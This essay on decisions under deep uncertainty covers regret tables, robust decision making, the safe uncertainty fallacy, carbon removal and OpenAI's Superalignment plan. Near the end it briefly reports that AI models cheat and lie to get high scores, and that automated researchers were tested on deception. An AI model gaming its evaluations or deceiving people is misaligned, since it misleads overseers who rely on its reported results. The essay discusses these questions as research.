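A government deciding whether to replace its encryption has to choose before DARPA finishes testing quantum computers, using odds from experts who disagree. Sometimes the disagreement makes no difference. If early replacement is worthwhile whenever the chance of a code-breaking machine is above 1%, and the lowest serious estimate is 5%, the government can go ahead without finding out who is right. The decision is hard when some estimates are above the threshold and others are below it.

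### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting similar cases. Champagne makers can't tell which bottles will burst, but they lose about the same share each year, so they can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there are no similar cases to count. A manufacturer launching a new kind of product, for example, has to rely on judgement. Knight thought profit was largely the reward for bearing this uncertainty.

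John Maynard Keynes similarly said in 1937 that there was no scientific way to calculate the probability of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, or when a new invention would become obsolete.

Researchers now speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on, or do not trust, any single set of probabilities. They may also disagree about how the system works or how to value the results. AGI is a clear case, since Davidson's method alone gave probabilities from 1% to 18% that it would arrive by 2036, depending on his choices. Even under deep uncertainty people know something, so those who distrust every estimate between 1% and 18% may still have good reasons to reject 99%.

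### Using a best guess anyway

One response is to choose a probability and act on it. Its defenders point out that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. If preparing for a breakthrough is worthwhile only above a 5% chance, someone who trusts expected values and doesn't prepare is acting as if the chance were lower. Other people can also criticise a stated number and later score it against what happened.

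If we know nothing about a question and give every possibility an equal chance, the result depends on how we divide the possibilities. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that someone with no idea whether "bloxors are greeblic" should give it a 50% chance. Treating AGI's arrival before 2036 as the same kind of yes-or-no question would also give 50%. But if the possibilities are before 2036, between 2036 and 2100, after 2100 and never, equal shares give only 25% for the first period. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* notes that most Bayesian statisticians seem to accept that every prior is partly subjective.

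Daniel Ellsberg raised a different problem in 1961, using an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, as if black had less than a one-third chance. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black had more than a one-third chance. No single probability for black fits both choices. Either these people are making a mistake, or the difference between known and unknown odds matters in a way that one number can't express.

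A best guess can also leave out possibilities that nobody has thought of. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, uses an example from Feduzi and Runde in which a woman draws a yellow ball from an urn that she believed contained only red and black ones. She had given yellow a probability of zero, which Bayes's rule can't raise, so she has to start again with a new list of colours.

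She could have reserved some probability for "any other colour", but she had no way to know how much. People tend to reserve too little. When asked how likely they are to be late tomorrow, they often give a lower figure than the sum of their estimates for oversleeping, meeting traffic and stopping to talk to a friend. A forecaster can likewise underestimate the chance of a breakthrough by thinking too little about routes nobody has proposed.

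Derbyshire blames reliance on expected values for the British government's two-week delay in imposing a strict quarantine in early 2020. By one estimate, acting a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. But the fault seems to lie partly in using a single figure for how fast the virus was spreading. Suppose cases were equally likely to double every three days or every six. In two weeks they would grow about 25-fold or 5-fold, an average of 15-fold. A modeller who used the middle value of 4.5 days would expect less than 9-fold growth. Averaging over both speeds would have given a much stronger reason to act quickly.

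### Using a range

A forecaster who doesn't trust a single number can give a range. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a set of emissions scenarios and called them all equally sound. They led to projections of 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming over the century, while the previous upper figure had been 3.5°C. *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) describes the dispute that followed among climate scientists. Stephen Schneider and others objected that without probabilities, readers would choose scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović replied that nobody could reliably assign probabilities to social and economic trends so far ahead.

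Ha-Duong proposes a compromise in which one states only an upper limit. For example, "the probability is no more than 20%" allows for a probability close to zero. This suits a detailed story about the future, which we may be unable to rule out even though it is very unlikely to come true in every detail.

Someone whose choice changes when the chance of a breakthrough reaches 5% can decide if they know the chance is at most 3%, but not if they know only that it is at most 20%. These limits are also judgements, and a forecaster who can't defend an estimate of 8% may find it just as hard to explain why the chance can't be 25%.

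### Reasoning from possibilities alone

In Betz's approach, people sort outcomes by whether anyone has shown them to be possible or impossible, so they can reason about good and bad cases without assigning probabilities. The British economist George Shackle developed a related method, which Derbyshire wants risk analysts to adopt. Shackle asked how surprised we would be if an outcome occurred, on a scale from zero for no surprise to, say, ten for complete astonishment. We then compare the most striking good and bad outcomes of each choice by how much they matter and how surprising they would be.

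Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to 100%, so we can add a new possibility without changing our view of the old ones. The woman with the urn could add yellow to her list and still find each of the other colors as surprising as before.

The same feature makes the method poor at combining possibilities. In the mathematical version that Ha-Duong describes, a set of outcomes is only as possible as its most possible member. Five independent routes to a goal would therefore make success no more possible than the best route alone, whereas with ordinary probabilities each extra route raises the chance that at least one works.

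Derbyshire likes that the scale is purely psychological, but this means nobody can check whether a forecaster's "three out of ten" is well calibrated. Someone also still has to decide which outcomes to consider. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, has argued that this choice affects the decision as much as the rule people then apply.

### One decision, several answers

Suppose that a breakthrough would cause a loss of 200 to anyone unprepared for it. Preparing costs 10 and prevents the whole loss. If the chance of the breakthrough is p, the expected loss without preparation is 200p, so preparing is worthwhile when

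200p > 10, or p > 5%

Now suppose that the estimates run from 1% to 20%. This table compares several ways of choosing.

| Method | Loss or regret if we prepare | Loss or regret if we do nothing | Better choice | Highest cost at which we would still prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at 1% | 10 | 2 | Do nothing | 2 |
| Expected loss at 20% | 10 | 40 | Prepare | 40 |
| Worst outcome | 10 | 200 | Prepare | 200 |
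| Greatest regret over the outcomes | 10 | 190 | Prepare | 100 |
| Greatest regret over the estimates | 8 | 30 | Prepare | 21 |

Regret is the difference between how well we did and how well we could have done had we known whether the breakthrough would come. If we prepare and it doesn't come, our regret is the 10 we spent. If we do nothing and it comes, we lose 200 when we could have lost 10, so our regret is 190.

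The last row compares the choices by the true odds instead of by the outcome. If the true chance is 1%, preparing has an expected cost 8 higher than doing nothing. If it is 20%, doing nothing has an expected cost 30 higher than preparing.

Doing nothing is the better choice only on the lowest estimates, but averaging the estimates can support either choice, depending on which average is used. The ordinary average of 1% and 20% is 10.5%, which is high enough to justify preparing. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 4.5%, which is too low to justify it.

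The problem with comparing worst outcomes is that we would pay up to 200 to prepare even if everyone agreed that the chance was one in a million. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore defends this kind of reasoning only when people lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain by taking the chance, and could not accept the worst outcome. Paying 10 to avoid losing 200 comes close to meeting these conditions, but paying 150 doesn't.

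Comparing regrets over the outcomes also ignores the estimates, and in this example it gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance. Comparing regrets over the estimates is more sensible here because it takes into account how much the forecasters disagree. But a single extreme forecaster can change the answer by widening the range.

Another method, the Hurwicz criterion, takes a weighted average of each plan's best and worst outcomes. Someone who uses it will do nothing only if they give the worst outcome a weight below 5%. This is the same threshold as before, although they now call the number a weight instead of a probability.

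### Looking for plans that fail less often

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for cases where the odds cannot be trusted. They look for a plan that does reasonably well in many different futures, rather than the best plan for one predicted future.

1. The people responsible agree on their goals, list the plans they are considering and identify what they don't know.
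2. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the unknowns.
3. They find the futures in which a plan fails and look for the conditions those futures share.
4. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.
5. They choose signs to watch for, and decide in advance what to do if the signs appear.

We consider probabilities only after finding the conditions under which a plan fails. We can then ask how likely those conditions would have to be for another plan to be better. People may agree on the answer even if they disagree about everything else.

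The fifth step can add a better option to the invented decision. Suppose that for a cost of 1 we can watch for signs of the breakthrough, and that if it is coming we have an 80% chance of spotting it in time to prepare. If it comes, we then lose 1 for watching, plus 10 if we spotted it or 200 if we missed it. Ignoring false alarms, the expected losses are:

| Plan | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 20% |
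|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 40 |
| Prepare now | 10 | 10 |
| Watch, with an 80% chance of spotting it | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| Watch, with a 20% chance of spotting it | 2.6 | 33.4 |

Watching for signs of the breakthrough is best or nearly best whichever estimate is right, as long as the signs give good warning. If they give poor warning and the breakthrough is fairly likely, watching is hardly better than doing nothing. If Yudkowsky is right that people will always be able to argue about the signs of AGI, a plan to wait for them is much less robust than it looks.

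The US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River used robust decision making in a study published in 2012. They combined many possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 simulated futures up to 2060. The analysts then looked for what the bad futures had in common, and found that Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, was vulnerable when the river's long-term flow averaged less than about 15 million acre-feet a year and its driest eight years averaged less than about 13 million. Saving water on farms and in cities helped in nearly every future, while expensive options such as desalination were needed mainly in the drier ones.

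The dry conditions came quickly. The river averaged less than 13 million acre-feet a year between 2000 and 2022, and in July 2022 Lake Mead fell to its lowest level since engineers first filled it in the 1930s. The study had left the choice of measures to the states, but rules from 2007 already required some states to take less water when officials expected the lake to start the year at or below 1,075 feet above sea level. Officials first applied the rule in August 2021. The cuts were too small to stop the decline, which shows that agreeing on a warning sign is not enough if the agreed response is too weak. In 2022 the government asked for much larger cuts.

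Robust decision making can test a plan only in futures that its model can produce. If analysts report that a plan fails in 30% of futures, readers may take that for a 30% chance of failure, but the figure depends on which futures the analysts included. The method works best for systems that people know how to model, such as a river. Nobody has a trusted model of how researchers discover new ideas, so for AGI people would have to work through a few contrasting futures by hand.

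### The safe uncertainty fallacy

People often respond to deep uncertainty by doing nothing. Alexander calls one version of this the safe uncertainty fallacy, in which someone argues that because nobody can predict how a situation will turn out, it will be fine. In the invented decision, this would mean refusing to prepare because the estimates run from 1% to 20%, even though most of that range favours preparing.

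Alexander was criticising *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay on the risks of AI by the economist Tyler Cowen, which The Free Press republished in 2023. Cowen argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including human extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also distrusts long arguments about catastrophe. He thinks people who keep arguing tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to imagine than the many adjustments that might prevent it.

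Alexander rejects three ways to turn this into an argument for low risk. The first is that past inventions haven't killed everyone, so the base rate is close to zero. He replies that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which would give a base rate close to 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred scenarios, so it has about a 1% chance. He replies that if a 100-mile-long alien starship approached the Earth, we couldn't make ourselves safer by thinking up more peaceful reasons for its visit. The third is that we should ignore a danger until somebody proves it. He compares this to doctors who thought they could relax because there were no studies on whether the new coronavirus spread between people.

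These replies are convincing, though the second also undermines his own 50% for bloxors, which depends on an equally arbitrary way of dividing the possibilities. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI* drew a better conclusion, that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

Cowen has a stronger argument that Alexander mostly leaves aside. He says people can't choose to keep the world as it is, because a period of unusual stability is ending anyway. Slowing AI would also have unpredictable results. The United States might lose its lead to China, and people might lose tools that would help with other dangers. Cowen doesn't oppose all precautions, and he has funded work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend.

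Cowen is right that uncertainty applies both to stopping AI and to going ahead with it. If a critic opposes AI because it might cause a disaster, it is fair to ask whether stopping it might cause one too. But this only shows that we have to compare the two risks, and Cowen's confident advice to "take the plunge" requires the kind of long-range judgement that he says nobody can make. We could also choose something in between, such as going ahead while spending much more on safeguards.

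Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen has more recently asked people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias replies that most of the investment advice he has had from them, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, was optimistic and paid off well. That supports their view that AI would advance quickly, but it is little evidence about whether the result will be safe. Investments are a poor test of safety because nobody would be alive to collect the returns if AI caused human extinction.

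### Counting on carbon removal

The opposite mistake is to plan as if a hoped-for advance will arrive. In 2014 Sabine Fuss and colleagues examined 116 pathways, from what was then the IPCC's latest assessment, that were likely to keep warming below 2°C. They found that 101 relied on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The main method was to grow plants, burn them for energy, capture the carbon dioxide and bury it. Engineers already knew how to do each step, so this wasn't strictly a breakthrough, but nobody had done it at anything like the necessary scale. Some of the pathways needed crops covering one to two times the area of India.

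Removal appears in the models' results partly because they calculate the cheapest way to meet a target and give less weight to distant costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, paying $100 to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide in 50 years counts as less than $9 today, so almost any cut in emissions now looks expensive by comparison.

In 2016 the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called relying on future carbon dioxide removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If the removal never happens, later generations can't undo the earlier emissions by cutting their own. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C, so if a plan counts on removing 500 billion tonnes and the removal fails, the planet will end up more than 0.2°C warmer than planned.

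Defenders of the pathways reply that modellers are exploring what would have to happen to meet a target, not recommending a plan. They also point out that some emissions, such as those from farming and long flights, are very hard to eliminate, so reaching net zero will require some removal anyway. Both replies are fair, but it is dangerous for a government to base its emissions targets on a pathway that assumes removal while doing little to develop it.

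*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a 2024 report, estimated that people were removing about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and that meeting the Paris Agreement's temperature goal would take 7 to 9 billion tonnes a year by 2050. Nearly all of the existing removal came from planting and managing forests. Newer methods together removed about 1.3 million tonnes a year. Modellers have since published pathways that use much less removal, but these require faster cuts in emissions or much lower demand for energy.

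### Solving alignment in four years

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan that openly depended on breakthroughs. OpenAI wrote that nobody had a way to control a superintelligent AI and that existing methods would stop working once people could no longer judge what the AI was doing. It still aimed to solve the core technical problems by July 2027. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use many copies to solve the rest of the problem. It promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

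It gave reasons for optimism. Several ideas had shown promise in early experiments, researchers had better ways to measure progress, and they could study many of the problems in existing models. It admitted that it might fail, and said that its findings would then help the company and others to "plan appropriately". But it didn't say that it would stop building more capable systems if the alignment research fell behind.

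OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it and just after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen unnamed sources who said that the team never got close to the promised share and that managers routinely refused its requests for more computing power. One source said nobody had defined whether the promise meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on testing the models under development than on theories about future ones.

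We can't tell from this whether the technical plan would have worked, just as fusion's missed dates don't show what full funding would have achieved. The deadline hasn't passed either. But according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman told Fortune in 2026, "We have not solved alignment", and said he believed no other lab had. He also said people shouldn't see alignment as a problem they can solve once and set aside, which suggests the 2023 goal may have been badly framed.

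Some people still defend the idea of an automated alignment researcher. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, writes that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues for trying extremely hard to make one work, despite the many ways it could fail. If AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI while safety work still depends on a few slow humans, safety will fall behind. That is a good reason to fund the research, but not a reason to assume it will succeed.

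Some of the easier parts have begun. Anthropic has tested automated researchers on failures, such as deception, that they can measure with public benchmarks. It distinguishes these from tasks whose results people struggle to judge, which are the tasks OpenAI most needed help with in 2023. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, concludes that nobody can yet count on any available fix for models that cheat and lie to get high scores.

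OpenAI has since moved towards making progress conditional on safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by Altman and Brockman that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold. This is closer to the fifth step of robust decision making than the 2023 plan was, because a failure to find a safe method would change what companies do. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI's preferred measure, how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture all improvements in reasoning.

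### Preparing for a breakthrough is not relying on it

The same probability can justify preparing for a breakthrough without justifying a plan that depends on it, because being wrong has different costs. In the invented decision, someone who prepares for a breakthrough that never comes loses 10. Now imagine a breakthrough that people hope for, such as a very cheap way to remove carbon dioxide. By relying on it, a government saves 10 on other measures if it arrives but suffers a loss of 200 if it doesn't. Relying on it is worthwhile only when

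10p > 200(1 − p), or p > 95%

At a 20% chance, the government should not rely on the breakthrough, but it might well pay 10 for research if success would be worth 200, because a 5% chance is enough to justify that spending. The estimates, from 1% to 20%, are all far below the 95% needed to rely on the breakthrough, so people who disagree about the odds can still agree not to rely on it, even if they can't agree on whether to fund the research.

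This is why Rabi was right to object when Fermi called a 10% chance of a chain reaction "remote". A 10% chance was enough to justify research and precautions, but not a war plan that depended on the bomb. Even in July 1945, after the first atomic bomb test had succeeded, American commanders were still preparing to invade Japan that November.
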